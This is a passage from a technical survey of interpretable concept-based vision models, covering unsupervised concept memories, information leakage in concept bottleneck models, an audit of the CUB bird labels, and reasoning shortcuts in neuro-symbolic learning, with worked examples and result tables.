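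4. It stores representatives. For each group, the memory holds the average encoding and some typical members, all paired with the group's symbol. In the symbol A3, "A" is the block and "3" is the group. The paper calls this memory a retrieval corpus.
5. It assigns symbols to new objects. The model compares each block of a new object with the stored encodings for that block and outputs the symbol of the nearest one.

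SysBinder learns by compressing images and reconstructing them. Nobody tells it which block to use for colour, or that objects have colours at all.

For a block encoding z and stored pairs of an encoding enc_l and a symbol v_l, the lookup is

l* = argmin_l d(enc_l, z), symbol = v_l*

where d is the Euclidean distance. Suppose that block H encodes colour with only two numbers, and that the groups H9 and H10 both contain purple objects while H2 contains blue ones. Two new purple objects arrive, a sphere at (4, 4) and a cube at (4, 1):

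| Stored encoding | Symbol | Distance to the sphere | Distance to the cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | H10 | 1 | 2 |
| (4, 6) | H9 | 2 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | H2 | 5 | 4 |

Both objects get the symbol H10. A purple cylinder at (4, 7) would get H9, although a person would see the same colour.

Unlike the correction memory of Steinmann and colleagues, this lookup has no maximum distance. If the model had never encountered orange, it would still give an orange object the symbol of some other colour.

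### Working out what a symbol stands for

The paper describes four ways to inspect a concept. Someone who wants to know whether H9 and H10 are the same colour could use all of them:

- Look at examples. The stored members of both groups turn out to be purple objects.
- Compare the groups. If H9 contained only shiny objects and H10 only dull ones, the split would have a meaning. If there is no visible difference, it probably has none.
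- Swap a block. The person takes the encoding of a red sphere, replaces block H with a stored encoding from H9 and lets the model generate the resulting image. Then they do the same with H10. If the sphere turns purple both times, the groups have the same effect.
- Check similarity. The distance between two groups shows how alike they are to the model. If purple encodings lay closer to yellow ones than to each other, SysBinder would have separated the colours badly.

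The swap gives the strongest evidence because it shows the effect of changing one block, whereas a set of examples can have several things in common. In the researchers' own test, inserting an encoding from another shape group changed the object's shape, but inserting one from the same group did not.

The two purple groups come from a real model trained on CLEVR-Easy, a version of CLEVR in which objects differ only in shape and colour. The same colour block also had a group with no clear meaning, and the shape block had three clear groups and one ambiguous one.

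### Merging, deleting and adding

To merge the purple groups, a person changes the symbol on every H10 entry to H9. The stored encodings do not change, so all three purple objects in the example now get H9.

Deleting H10 would be riskier. The sphere would move to H9, its next nearest entry, but the cube is closer to H2 and would become "blue". Deletion works better for a misplaced example or a group with no clear meaning.

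A person can also add entries to an existing group or as a new group with its own symbol. The researchers tested such edits on position, which varies continuously and so doesn't form natural groups. They sorted the existing position groups into "left" and "right", or replaced them all with encodings from selected images. After either change, a classifier could easily identify which half of the image an object was in.

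These changes affect only the memory. If SysBinder encodes two colours almost identically, relabelling will not separate them, and the network itself needs more training.

### How much information the symbols keep

NCB reduces the 2,048 numbers that describe an object to at most 16 symbols. To measure what this loses, the researchers trained decision trees to predict the true properties of CLEVR objects, such as "green" or "cube", from different encodings. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

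| Encoding | 2,000 labelled objects | 20 labelled objects |
|---|---|---|
| SysBinder's original numbers | 98.9 | 79.1 |
| NCB's symbols | 97.3 | 88.6 |
| SysBinder's numbers, rounded to its own internal codes | 86.2 | 49.8 |

The symbols keep nearly all the information about these properties, and they are easier to learn from when someone can label only a few objects.

But the result does not show that each symbol stands for one property. A decision tree can combine symbols from all the blocks, so "green" may be spread over several of them. CLEVR objects have only 15 property values (three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials), yet many blocks contained far more groups than that. Most had up to 50, and a few had many more, partly because some blocks encoded position. Naming every symbol would therefore require looking at many examples.

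### Visual Sudoku and the effect of revision

The researchers also built a harder test, CLEVR-Sudoku. Pictures of objects replace the digits, so every 1 might be a yellow sphere and every 2 a green cube. A few example pictures show which objects stand for which digit. A decision tree learns from these to translate NCB's symbols into digits, and an ordinary Sudoku program then solves the puzzle. Each puzzle starts with 51 pictures, and misreading just one can make the puzzle unsolvable.

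The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved, averaged over three runs, with one or ten example pictures per digit. The supervised model learned from property labels.

| Source of the concepts | CLEVR-Easy, 1 | CLEVR-Easy, 10 | CLEVR, 1 | CLEVR, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True properties | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Supervised model | 35.2 | 44.4 | 54.9 | 77.7 |
| SysBinder, rounded | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
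| NCB | 6.1 | 63.2 | 0.01 | 38.2 |
| NCB, revised by GPT-4 | 34.6 | 61.8 | 1.1 | 27.8 |
| NCB, simulated human revision | 54.4 | 70.1 | 3.2 | 49.0 |

With ten examples, NCB beat the supervised model on CLEVR-Easy but solved only half as many puzzles on full CLEVR. It misread just 4.5% of the pictures in full CLEVR, but those errors were enough to make it fail most of the puzzles.

Duplicate groups are a problem when examples are scarce. If the only example of a digit has the symbol H9, nothing in the examples leads the decision tree to give the same digit to an object with H10. This may be why revision helped most on CLEVR-Easy with one example.

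The researchers, however, simulated the human feedback with a decision tree trained on the true property labels, and deleted the groups that were unimportant in the tree. This procedure never merged groups, whereas a person might have merged the two purples. The improvement shows that well-informed deletions help, but people who have only the example pictures may choose worse ones.

GPT-4 had to rely on pictures. It listed the properties of each group's examples, and the researchers deleted groups whose examples had nothing in common and merged groups that shared a property. Because GPT-4's descriptions were inconsistent, the researchers deleted or merged too many groups, and the share of solved puzzles fell by about 10 percentage points on full CLEVR with ten examples. The experiment dates from 2024, and current models may well describe such pictures more reliably.

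Results also varied widely between runs. For full CLEVR with ten examples, the three runs solved about 92%, 53% and 2% of the puzzles after the simulated revision, judging from the published means and spreads. Without the failed run, the average rises to 72.7%, and the researchers note that a person could spot a run with poor encodings through the similarity inspection. Whether NCB finds usable concepts therefore depends partly on the random starting point.

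### Explanations made of unnamed symbols

In another experiment, the researchers trained a neural network to classify objects from NCB's symbols and determined which symbols it relied on. It used five symbols for the class "large, grey cube". Judging by their examples, three stood for grey, one for large, and one for either red or grey. For "large, blue sphere", one symbol covered both small objects and blue ones, and another covered blue, green and purple.

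The researchers summarised the first explanation as "a large gray object". The summary leaves out the cube, though the network may not have needed it, since neither of the other two classes contained large grey objects. It also does not mention that one of the symbols covers red objects too.

Such mixtures make it harder to remove a concept. In one version of the data, all the large cubes of one class were grey during training. The network classified 99.2% of similar images correctly, but only 79.3% once the cubes could be any colour. Switching off the grey symbols and retraining the network reduced the problem. But grey appears in four different blocks of the explanation above, so a person would have to find all four symbols, and switching off the mixed one would also discard information about red.

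### Concepts learned during classification

Hong, Park and Pavlic (2024), in *Concept-Centric Transformers*, use a memory whose entries form while the model learns to classify. The entries are slots that compete for parts of the image, much as in SysBinder. Each part of the image then attends to the slots, and the score for class i is a sum over the slots c:

score_i = Σ_c γ_c · β_ci

Here γ_c is the average attention slot c receives across the image, and β_ci is the slot's contribution to class i. A person can use these to see how much each slot counted towards the answer. But the slots are lists of numbers that the model updates for every image, so there are no stored examples to read, merge or delete. People can interpret a slot only by looking at the image regions it responds to.

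The best version classified 91.2% of the CUB birds correctly when trained with attribute labels and 90.9% without them. Because the difference is so small, we cannot use accuracy to tell whether the slots match the attributes. In a smaller model trained without attribute labels, one slot responded to the beak and upper body, and another to the beak, eyes and tail. On photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, one slot highlighted the background around hens. Hong and colleagues describe it as isolating the hens' outlines, but it could also be detecting the settings where people photograph hens.

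### From synthetic scenes to photographs

CLEVR is a favourable setting for NCB because its objects stand apart on a plain background and a program chooses their colours and shapes independently. In photographs, properties tend to occur together. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that "apple" and "red" are correlated, so a method that looks for statistically independent factors may not find the concepts that people use.

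Even on synthetic scenes, models do not always separate properties cleanly into blocks. Gandhi, Giri and colleagues (2026), in *LinSlot*, swapped blocks between objects and found that SysBinder handled size poorly on a harder version of CLEVR, even in its best run. Their own model separated properties better on the two simpler of three CLEVR-based datasets. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, such a model can recover the true factors, but not in a known order, so someone would still have to find out which block represents colour.

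They then tested whether changing one property, such as color from red to blue, shifts the encodings of different objects in the same direction. The average similarity, where 1 means identical directions, was between 0.56 and 0.75 on the CLEVR-based scenes but only 0.22 on MOVi-C, a set of more realistic rendered scenes. Gandhi and colleagues attribute the drop to errors in separating the objects.

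In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), who include some of NCB's developers, used NCB to get concepts from CLEVR-style scenes. A classifier built on NCB's symbols reached 98.9% accuracy on a three-class task with these scenes. For photographs, they considered it more appropriate to use CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and a fixed list of words from image captions.

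*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) also relies on existing models. A detector finds the objects, and a CLIP-based method describes each one in words. This raised accuracy from 58.8% to 68.8% when classifying photographs by rules about their objects. With a general-purpose detector not trained specifically on these kinds of objects, accuracy reached 62.4%. According to the paper, the words are sometimes wrong, especially for small objects. Both approaches supply named concepts, but neither tests whether NCB's clusters would make sense on photographs.

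In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues (2025) tested another model on both simple images and photographs. They trained it with class labels but no concept labels, then paired its concepts with human labels in the way that gave the best overall match. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement was 0.88 and 0.81 on two handwritten-digit tasks, but 0.60 on small everyday photographs, 0.58 on skin lesions and 0.55 on CUB. No competing method did better on any of these datasets. The model differs from NCB, but its results suggest that concepts learned without labels match human categories less well in photographs than in simple images.

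### When the name is wrong

A group can also be consistent and still get the wrong name. A person looking at a group of photographs of zebras in tall grass will probably name it "has stripes", even if the encoding depends on the grass. Swapping blocks may not show which feature the encoding depends on, because a model that has only encountered stripes and grass together may generate both.

Agreement between people does not rule out this mistake. In the same study, 72 people answered questions about sets of images, including what to call the concept each set illustrated. They agreed more on these names than on names for a competing model's concepts. This shows that the images in a set had something noticeable in common, but it might not be what the model responded to. For example, one concept covered close-up photographs of small animals. Everyone could call it "small animal" even if the model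 was responding to the blurred background of a close-up.

Automatic naming has the same weakness. In *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), a simple classifier learns to separate a group's images from all others, using CLIP's encodings. The method then scores 20,000 common English words with this classifier and names the group after the highest-scoring word. Every group therefore gets a name, even if no word fits it well. *CFM* (2026) reports that names become more accurate when the candidate words are not limited to nouns.

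The names given to learned concepts can be tested. *DisParQ* (2026) describes a model that learns concepts for parts of objects without text, and checks whether the name assigned to a region matches its object or part label. This can reveal that a concept named "beak" actually covers branches. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), which deals with text, warns that a generated name can sound plausible even when the evidence for it is weak. It therefore checks separately whether the examples support a name and whether the model uses the concept in its predictions.

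A few labels during training can also tie concepts to intended properties. Tiwari, Schwalbe and Finzel (2026) tried this in *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual reasoning*, using photographs of skin lesions with labels for 1% of the data. When a program that learns logical rules used the resulting concepts, its accuracy on three diagnostic rules was 32%, 35% and 87%, so the labels were enough for only one of the rules.

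## Labelled concepts that carry extra information or rest on the wrong evidence

With labelled concepts, nobody has to guess what a group of examples stands for. But a label only specifies what the encoder should output for each training image. The output can still carry information beyond the concept, which is called leakage. It can also depend on the wrong part of the image, as when "has stripes" responds to grass.

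### How a probability can carry the answer

Suppose a CBM has to tell cats from dogs and has only one concept, "fur". Both animals have fur, so a model that used only the concept could do no better than guess. But the encoder can learn to output 0.9 for cats and 0.6 for dogs, and the task predictor can learn to answer "cat" whenever the value is above 0.75:

| Photograph | Label for "fur" | Encoder's output | Rounded | Answer | Answer after a person sets "fur" to 1 |
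|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | true | 0.9 | true | cat | cat |
| Dog | true | 0.6 | true | dog | cat |

Both outputs round to "true", so concept accuracy is 100%, and every answer is right. But if a person confirms that the dog has fur, the model's answer changes from right to wrong.

This simplifies an example by Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their model has the concepts "fur" and "tail", and the animal can be read from which value is higher. They point out that someone inspecting such a model can never be sure whether a value reflects the concept or encodes something else.

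Joint training rewards this kind of code. Lowering the output for dogs from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the usual concept penalty for dogs from 0.11 to 0.51. But a model that cannot tell cats from dogs has an average task penalty of at least 0.69, and the code removes nearly all of it. If the task predictor were sensitive enough, outputs of 0.90 for cats and 0.89 for dogs would also work, and the concept penalty would rise by only about 0.01.

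Leakage has a formal definition based on mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If Y is the answer, C the true concept and Ĉ the value that the model passes on, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* defines task leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the true value of "fur" carries no information about the animal, but the encoder's value carries one bit, enough to tell which it is. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the encoder's value for one concept carries more information about another concept than the first concept's true value does.

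Hard concepts remove this code, because both animals get the value "true". Havasi and colleagues explain that hard models are often less accurate because important concepts are missing, and because the encoder predicts each concept separately and may output both "fur" and "scales" for the same animal. They propose a side channel for the missing information and an encoder that uses its earlier concept predictions to make later ones.

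### The early findings

Two short papers from 2021 first drew attention to these problems. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models to grade arthritis from knee x-rays using one of the ten concepts at a time. A predictor given the concept's true value had a typical error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, so their single value must have carried information beyond the concept. With all ten concepts, the joint model's error was 0.42, hardly better than with one. Models trained independently or sequentially had errors much closer to those of the predictor given the true values.

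Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output, for bird photographs in which the models had predicted the concept correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training, so preventing leakage had not tied the concepts to the right body parts. They concluded that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images. That is a strong conclusion from a few examples, and they acknowledged that existing saliency methods may not suit these models.

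Leakage can also occur without joint training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder on the concepts "is 4" and "is 5", using images that contained no 4s or 5s, so every concept label was "false". They then froze the encoder and trained a task predictor to tell odd digits from even ones. These labels couldn't help with that task, so they expected 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%. The encoder's outputs still varied slightly with the main way the images differed, and the task predictor used that variation.

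Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts can help a model predict an answer. They labelled images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 "true" or "false" at random, and repeated this to create 100 concepts. A task predictor then distinguished odd from even digits with 92.4% accuracy using the encoder's probabilities and 78.3% using the true-or-false labels. A concept's usefulness for predicting an answer is therefore poor evidence that the two are related. In their example, a predicted probability of increased tremors may help to identify Parkinson's disease even if tremors themselves do not.

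The 78.3% result also shows that hard concepts can carry unintended information. Each random label gives little information about the digit, but many of them together narrow down what the image looks like.

A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. Those two concepts determine the answer when they agree, but the answer depends on the third number when they disagree. The two concepts alone therefore allow at most 75% accuracy. Jointly trained models exceeded 90% if the weight on the concept labels was not too high. Mahinpei and colleagues tried adding an unlabelled value to hold the missing concept, but it did not do so reliably, and the labelled values still leaked.

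### Why predicting a concept does not create a bottleneck

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. Concept supervision requires only that the concept can be predicted from its assigned part of the representation, so that part can also contain other information. In the extreme case, the part assigned to "fur" could encode the entire photograph and still meet the requirement.

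They therefore add the reverse requirement, that the concept's label must predict the number the encoder produces. For a true-or-false concept, training penalises the encoder for the squared distance between its number z and a fixed target t:

penalty = γ · (z − t)², where t = 3 if the concept is true and −3 if it is false

The weight γ sets how strict the constraint is. In the fur example, cats and dogs would both have the target 3, so the constraint would penalize different numbers for the two animals. The model also adds random noise to each number, which makes very small differences hard to use.

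To test the constraint, Almudévar and colleagues withheld some properties of the images from the concept labels. They then measured how much of the uncertainty about these properties the model's representation removed, beyond what the concepts already revealed. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain simple objects with known properties, and the task is to identify an object's shape. The other two datasets contain photographs. All figures are percentages:

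| Dataset | Leakage, CBM | Leakage, low γ | Leakage, high γ | Accuracy, CBM | Accuracy, low γ | Accuracy, high γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |

On the simple objects, a strict constraint removed the leakage but also most of the accuracy. Two models that pass on only hard concepts also scored low there, at about 24% and 30%, so the concepts alone allow roughly this level of accuracy, and the CBM's near-perfect scores depended on leakage.

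The model with a low γ still identified every shape on Shapes3D, although its measured leakage was only 2.5%, so information about the shape must have been getting through. A low score does not rule out other leaks, because the measurement covered only the withheld properties, such as wall colour.

The constraint made much less difference on the photographs. On CIFAR-10 it left nearly all the leakage, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely is still difficult on varied data. Concept accuracy hardly changed on any dataset. The constrained models responded better to corrections than ordinary CBMs, whose errors sometimes grew as more concepts were corrected.

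*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* proposes a related penalty on the total information in the concepts about the image. It measures leakage with an impurity score, which is above zero if the model's concept values reveal more about one another than the true labels do. On CUB, the penalty lowered the score of a jointly trained soft model from 4.69 to about 2.0, and class accuracy rose from 70.8% to 72.7%. Hard models without the penalty still scored between 3.8 and 4.3.

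*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues for tolerating some leakage because concept sets are rarely complete. For example, a model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles if it can use only its concepts. In the paper's tests on CUB, removing concepts reduced accuracy most in the models that limited leakage. The paper calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still responds well to corrections, and it recommends training models to answer correctly when all their concepts have been corrected. Such training cannot help the model in the table above, because once a person sets "fur" to 1, the task predictor receives the same input for cats and dogs. It could get both right only if information about the animal also reached it by a route that the correction does not overwrite, such as a side channel. The training also would not show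 a person who reads "fur: 0.6" whether the number expresses doubt about the fur or identifies a dog.

None of these remedies affects which part of the image a concept depends on. If stripes and grass always occurred together in training, an encoder that outputs 3 for every photograph with grass and −3 for every other would perfectly satisfy the constraint of Almudévar and colleagues.

### Labels for features that the picture does not show

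The labels in CUB make encoders more likely to use the wrong evidence. Crowd workers originally labelled the photographs, one worker per photograph, but most researchers replace these labels with the majority vote for each species.

If a species usually shows yellow legs, all its photographs get the label "yellow legs", even those where grass or water hides the legs. In those photographs, an encoder can match the label only by using something other than the legs. The majority vote also erases differences within a species. If most of the photographs show red males, the brown females get the label "red" too, and "brown" is marked false for them.

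*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sets of labels and found that they agree on only about 82% of all photograph-concept pairs. Counting only the labels that workers were certain about raises this to about 84%. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw a feature that the species label marks as absent. In the rest, the worker did not see a feature that the species label marks as present.

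CBMs match the species labels on about 95% of pairs. Some of the disagreement between the workers' labels and the species labels comes from the workers' mistakes, so an encoder that followed the visible evidence might do somewhat better than 82%. But Saralajew and colleagues argue that scoring far above that requires predicting what is typical of the species instead of what the photograph shows. An encoder could get every concept right by recognising the species and reproducing its list of attributes, without examining any of them, so high concept accuracy on CUB is grounds for suspicion as well as confidence.

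### Where the accuracy on CUB comes from

Saralajew and colleagues tested how well the concepts alone predict a bird's species by training classifiers on the workers' labels for each photograph, without the images. The best of three types, a small neural network, correctly identified 37.5% of the test birds, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Published concept-based models often exceed 70%.

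They treat the 37.5% as a reference point rather than a ceiling, because the workers' labels contain errors and an encoder can detect shades of a feature that a yes-or-no label does not record. Still, the gap is large enough to raise the question of where the remaining accuracy comes from.

They tested this with leakage probes. A probe is a simple linear classifier that learns to predict the species from a model's concept values after the model has finished training. If the model itself is clearly more accurate than the probe, it probably uses information that the concept values do not contain. Saralajew and colleagues probed a jointly trained CBM and a Concept Embedding Model, training each on both sets of labels. The accuracies, in percent, were as follows:

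| Model and labels | Model's own answers | Probe on probabilities | Probe on rounded values |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, species labels | 72.6 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Concept Embedding Model, species labels | 76.9 | 69.7 | 69.5 |
| CBM, labels per photograph | 58.2 | 57.2 | 52.1 |
| Concept Embedding Model, labels per photograph | 67.5 | 52.2 | 38.8 |

The Concept Embedding Model was more accurate than a probe on its concept probabilities, by 7 points with species labels and by 15 with labels for each photograph. A probe on its internal vectors came within 2 points of the model's accuracy in both cases, so the vectors held the missing information, which people don't see if they inspect only the concept probabilities.

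The ordinary CBM had a much smaller gap, which may simply be because its task predictor and the probe were trained differently. Its concept values still contained far more information about the species than the reference point would suggest. With species labels, rounding the values to true or false removed almost none of this information. Even with labels per photograph, the rounded values gave 52.1%, well above the 37.5% from the workers' own labels. Rounding removes the difference between 0.6 and 0.9, but the pattern across 112 rounded values can still identify a species.

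With species labels, that pattern closely resembles the species' own list of attributes. The Concept Embedding Model's rounded values differed from the nearest list on about 4 of 112 attributes on average, and choosing the species with the nearest list was right for 70.5% of the birds.

Saralajew and colleagues then built a model that can compute each concept only from a small patch of the image. The largest patch measured 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of the image. They trained it on the species labels for the concepts alone, so the answers could not influence the concept values, and again used a probe to measure how much those values revealed about the species:

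| Area available to each concept | Concept accuracy (%) | Species accuracy of the probe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image | 95.8 | 72.1 |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4 | 42.8 |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0 | 32.0 |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2 | 15.9 |

Most of the information about the species disappeared when the concepts were computed from patches that left out the rest of the bird and its surroundings. However, the smallest patches cannot show a whole shape or pattern. Changing the patch size also meant changing the network, so patch size may not be the only cause of the differences.

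Training the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and answers improved its answers by making its concepts worse. The probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90% to 71%.

### Testing which body part a concept depends on

The patch model makes it possible to trace every concept value to one place in the photograph. CUB marks the positions of 15 body parts, so Saralajew and colleagues could check whether a concept's strongest response lay near the right one. They counted a response as correct if it was within about 34 pixels of the marked part, in images 224 pixels wide, and considered only concepts that were present and that the model had predicted. The table shows the share of correct responses, in percent:

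| Body part in the concept's name | Trained on species labels | Trained on labels per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80 | 59 |
| Body | 18 | 46 |
| Wing | 21 | 39 |
| Tail | 1 | 8 |
| Leg | 3 | 4 |

When the concept labels were set by species, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. The head is a good guide to the species, and therefore to every label.

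Labelling each photograph instead of each species made the responses more accurate for every part except the head, but accuracy for tails and legs remained near zero, perhaps partly because they are small and often at the edge of the bird. In a stricter test, Saralajew and colleagues compared concepts that name the same feature on different body parts, and checked whether the response was closer to the right part. It was closer to the right part 52% of the time with species labels and 57% with labels per photograph, where chance is 50%.

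Standard CBMs and Concept Embedding Models combine information from the whole image, so this test does not apply to them, but an occlusion test does. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part named in a concept and measured how far the concept's value fell, then compared this with blurring random areas and unrelated parts. If the concept "black wings" depends on the wings, blurring them should lower its value more than blurring anything else.

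In the Concept Embedding Model, blurring the right part lowered the probability by only 0.034 on average, just 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet the same blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. The prediction depended on the blurred area, but the concept values hardly changed, so inspecting them would not show why the prediction was different.

The patch model responded much more strongly. Blurring the named part lowered its values, on a scale from −1 to 1, by 0.437 on average, compared with 0.082 for random areas. Most of this drop came from head concepts, whose values fell by 0.755, while the values of all other concepts fell by only 0.135. The two models use different scales and image crops, so their figures are not directly comparable.

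These are serious failures if a concept is supposed to describe what the picture shows, but the encoders did what the species labels trained them to do. A crow keeps the label "black wings" even when its wings are hidden, so a value that stays high when the wings are blurred is correct according to the label. Better training methods alone will not solve this, because under these labels a model is counted as correct when it predicts parts that the picture doesn't show.

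The mismatch also affects corrections. Suppose a person looks at a bird's beak and sets "curved beak" to true. If the encoder's value for that concept reflects the whole species, a task predictor trained on such values treats the correction as evidence for a species, although the person meant only the beak. The audit did not test interventions, so it does not show how often this changes an answer.

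### Which memory models are exposed

CMR is well protected against leakage through its concept values. Debot and colleagues round them to true or false, and during training they evaluate the rules on the true concept labels instead of the encoder's outputs, so the rules never learn to distinguish 0.6 from 0.9. Information beyond the concepts can still reach the answer through the selector's choice of rule.

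CMR has no protection against concepts that rest on the wrong evidence. If it was trained on the usual CUB labels, every sooty albatross had the same list of attributes, and the prototype term would favour a rule that copies the list. That rule includes a hooked bill, grey wings and a black crown, so it appears to check three body parts. But the rulebook would be identical if the encoder predicted all three attributes from the head alone.

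H-CMR rounds its concept values too, but the vectors its selector receives can leak extra information, as in a Concept Embedding Model. Its rules also pass wrong evidence from one concept to the next.

Leakage in CB2M depends on the underlying CBM. Steinmann and colleagues trained the concept encoder and task predictor independently, so the predictor could not learn to use extra information encoded in the concept predictions. The correction memory can reveal that a concept rests on the wrong evidence only when the model makes a mistake. On CUB, an encoder that predicts "black wings" from the head will rarely make one, because its answer usually matches the species-level labels.

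## Why accurate predictions do not settle what concepts mean

Concept labels are expensive, so many models learn their concepts from the answers alone. Even if such a model answers every question correctly, its concepts can differ from the intended ones.

Take a model that has to say whether two handwritten digits add up to an odd or an even number. For each image it outputs one concept, the digit from 0 to 9, and a fixed rule then adds the two digits and checks the sum. Training supplies the images and the right answers, but no labels for the digits. The model can solve the task by reading the digits, or by outputting 1 for every odd digit and 0 for every even one:

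| Images show | Concepts if it reads the digits | Sum | Concepts if it outputs 1 or 0 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 6 | 3, 6 | 9 | 1, 0 | 1 | odd |
| 7 and 5 | 7, 5 | 12 | 1, 1 | 2 | even |
| 8 and 4 | 8, 4 | 12 | 0, 0 | 0 | even |

Outputting 1 or 0 gives the right answer for all 100 pairs of digits. Neither more training data nor a test on new images would expose this, because the answers contain no mistakes.

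### Shortcuts under fixed rules

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives a systematic account of reasoning shortcuts, which are solutions that fit the training answers as well as any solution can but use concepts that differ from the true ones. The paper studies models whose task predictor is a set of rules supplied by people.

The main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A model can label both as "red light" and still make every stopping decision correctly, even if the training data cover every possible scene. When it stops for a pedestrian, it wrongly gives a red light as the reason. If engineers reuse its concepts in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will also drive on when there are people in the road.

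The rules are correct in both vehicles. The car's answers never required the model to tell pedestrians from red lights, but the ambulance's do.

### When the model also learns the rules

A CBM usually learns its task predictor as well, so its concepts and rules can go wrong together. Bortolotti and colleagues call the result a joint reasoning shortcut. They illustrate it with a biased version of the parity task, where the training pairs include every combination of even and odd digits except an even digit followed by an odd one.

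A model can fit these data by outputting 1 for odd digits and 0 for even ones, then subtracting the second value from the first. The difference is 0 for the training pairs with an even sum and 1 for those with an odd sum, so the model gets every training answer right without learning the digits or addition. It fails on a 2 followed by a 3, where the difference is −1.

The error may be in only one of the two parts. A model may learn the right rule but merge digits, as in the table above, or it may read every digit correctly but learn a rule that works only for the training pairs.

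### A formal test of meaning

To say when a model has avoided all this, Bortolotti and colleagues define the intended semantics. Let g be the true concepts in an image and α(g) the concepts that the encoder outputs for such images. Let β(c) be the task predictor's answer for the concepts c, and β* the correct rule. The model has the intended semantics if

α(g) = ψ(P(g)) and β(c) = β*(P⁻¹(ψ⁻¹(c)))

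where P puts the concepts in a different order and ψ gives each concept's values new names, one new name per old one. In words, the learned concepts equal the true ones up to reordering and relabelling, and the task predictor undoes that change before it applies the correct rule.

Suppose the encoder outputs 5 for every 3 and 3 for every 5. For images of a 3 and a 4, it outputs 5 and 4. If the task predictor treats a 5 as a 3, it computes the right answer for 3 and 4, so the model passes the test. The parity shortcut fails because it maps 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 all to 1, and no renaming can separate them again.

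The test checks whether the encoder's outputs match the true concepts, but not what evidence the encoder used to produce them. An encoder that detects grass instead of stripes would therefore pass if the two always occurred together in the data.

### How many shortcuts a task allows

The definition makes it possible to count shortcuts before training any model. The formula of Bortolotti and colleagues covers shortcuts that always give the same output for the same true concepts:

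number of shortcuts = pairs (α, β) with β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g in the training data − pairs with the intended semantics

In the parity task with only the digits 0 to 3 and a fixed rule, an encoder can give correct predictions in two ways. It can keep the parity of every digit, which leaves two possible outputs for each of the four digits, or 2⁴ = 16 encoders. It can also reverse the parity of every digit, because the two reversals cancel in the sum, which gives 16 more. If the model can also swap the two images, the total doubles to 64. Of these 64 solutions, one is intended and 63 are shortcuts.

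When the model also learns the rule, the number rises to about 111,000. (The paper's text gives its figures of 64 and about 100,000 for digits from 0 to 4, but they fit the four digits from 0 to 3. With five digits, the numbers are about 360 and 116 million.)

Most of this increase comes from parts of the learned rule that the model never uses. If the encoder outputs only two of the four values, the task predictor needs answers for only 4 of the 16 pairs. The other 12 answers can be anything, which alone gives 2¹² = 4,096 versions of the same shortcut. Counting such versions as one leaves about 127 joint shortcuts for four digits, roughly twice as many as with a fixed rule. For eight digits, the figures are about 4.2 million with a learned rule and 262,000 with a fixed one.

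The unused answers can still cause problems. If a person corrects a concept to "3" and the encoder has never output a 3, the task predictor has learned nothing about that value, so its new prediction is arbitrary.

The number of shortcuts also depends on the training data. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using addition with two training pairs, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A model that reads the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4 still gets both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training data removes every shortcut, because the first sum forces the model to read the 5 correctly and the remaining sums then determine the 4, the 3 and the 2.

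No amount of data helps with parity, because the rule itself treats different digits alike. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries, including those in modulo arithmetic, of which parity is the simplest case. It tests whether exactly one assignment of concepts fits the rules, which a program can check before anyone trains a model.

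### When right answers guarantee right concepts

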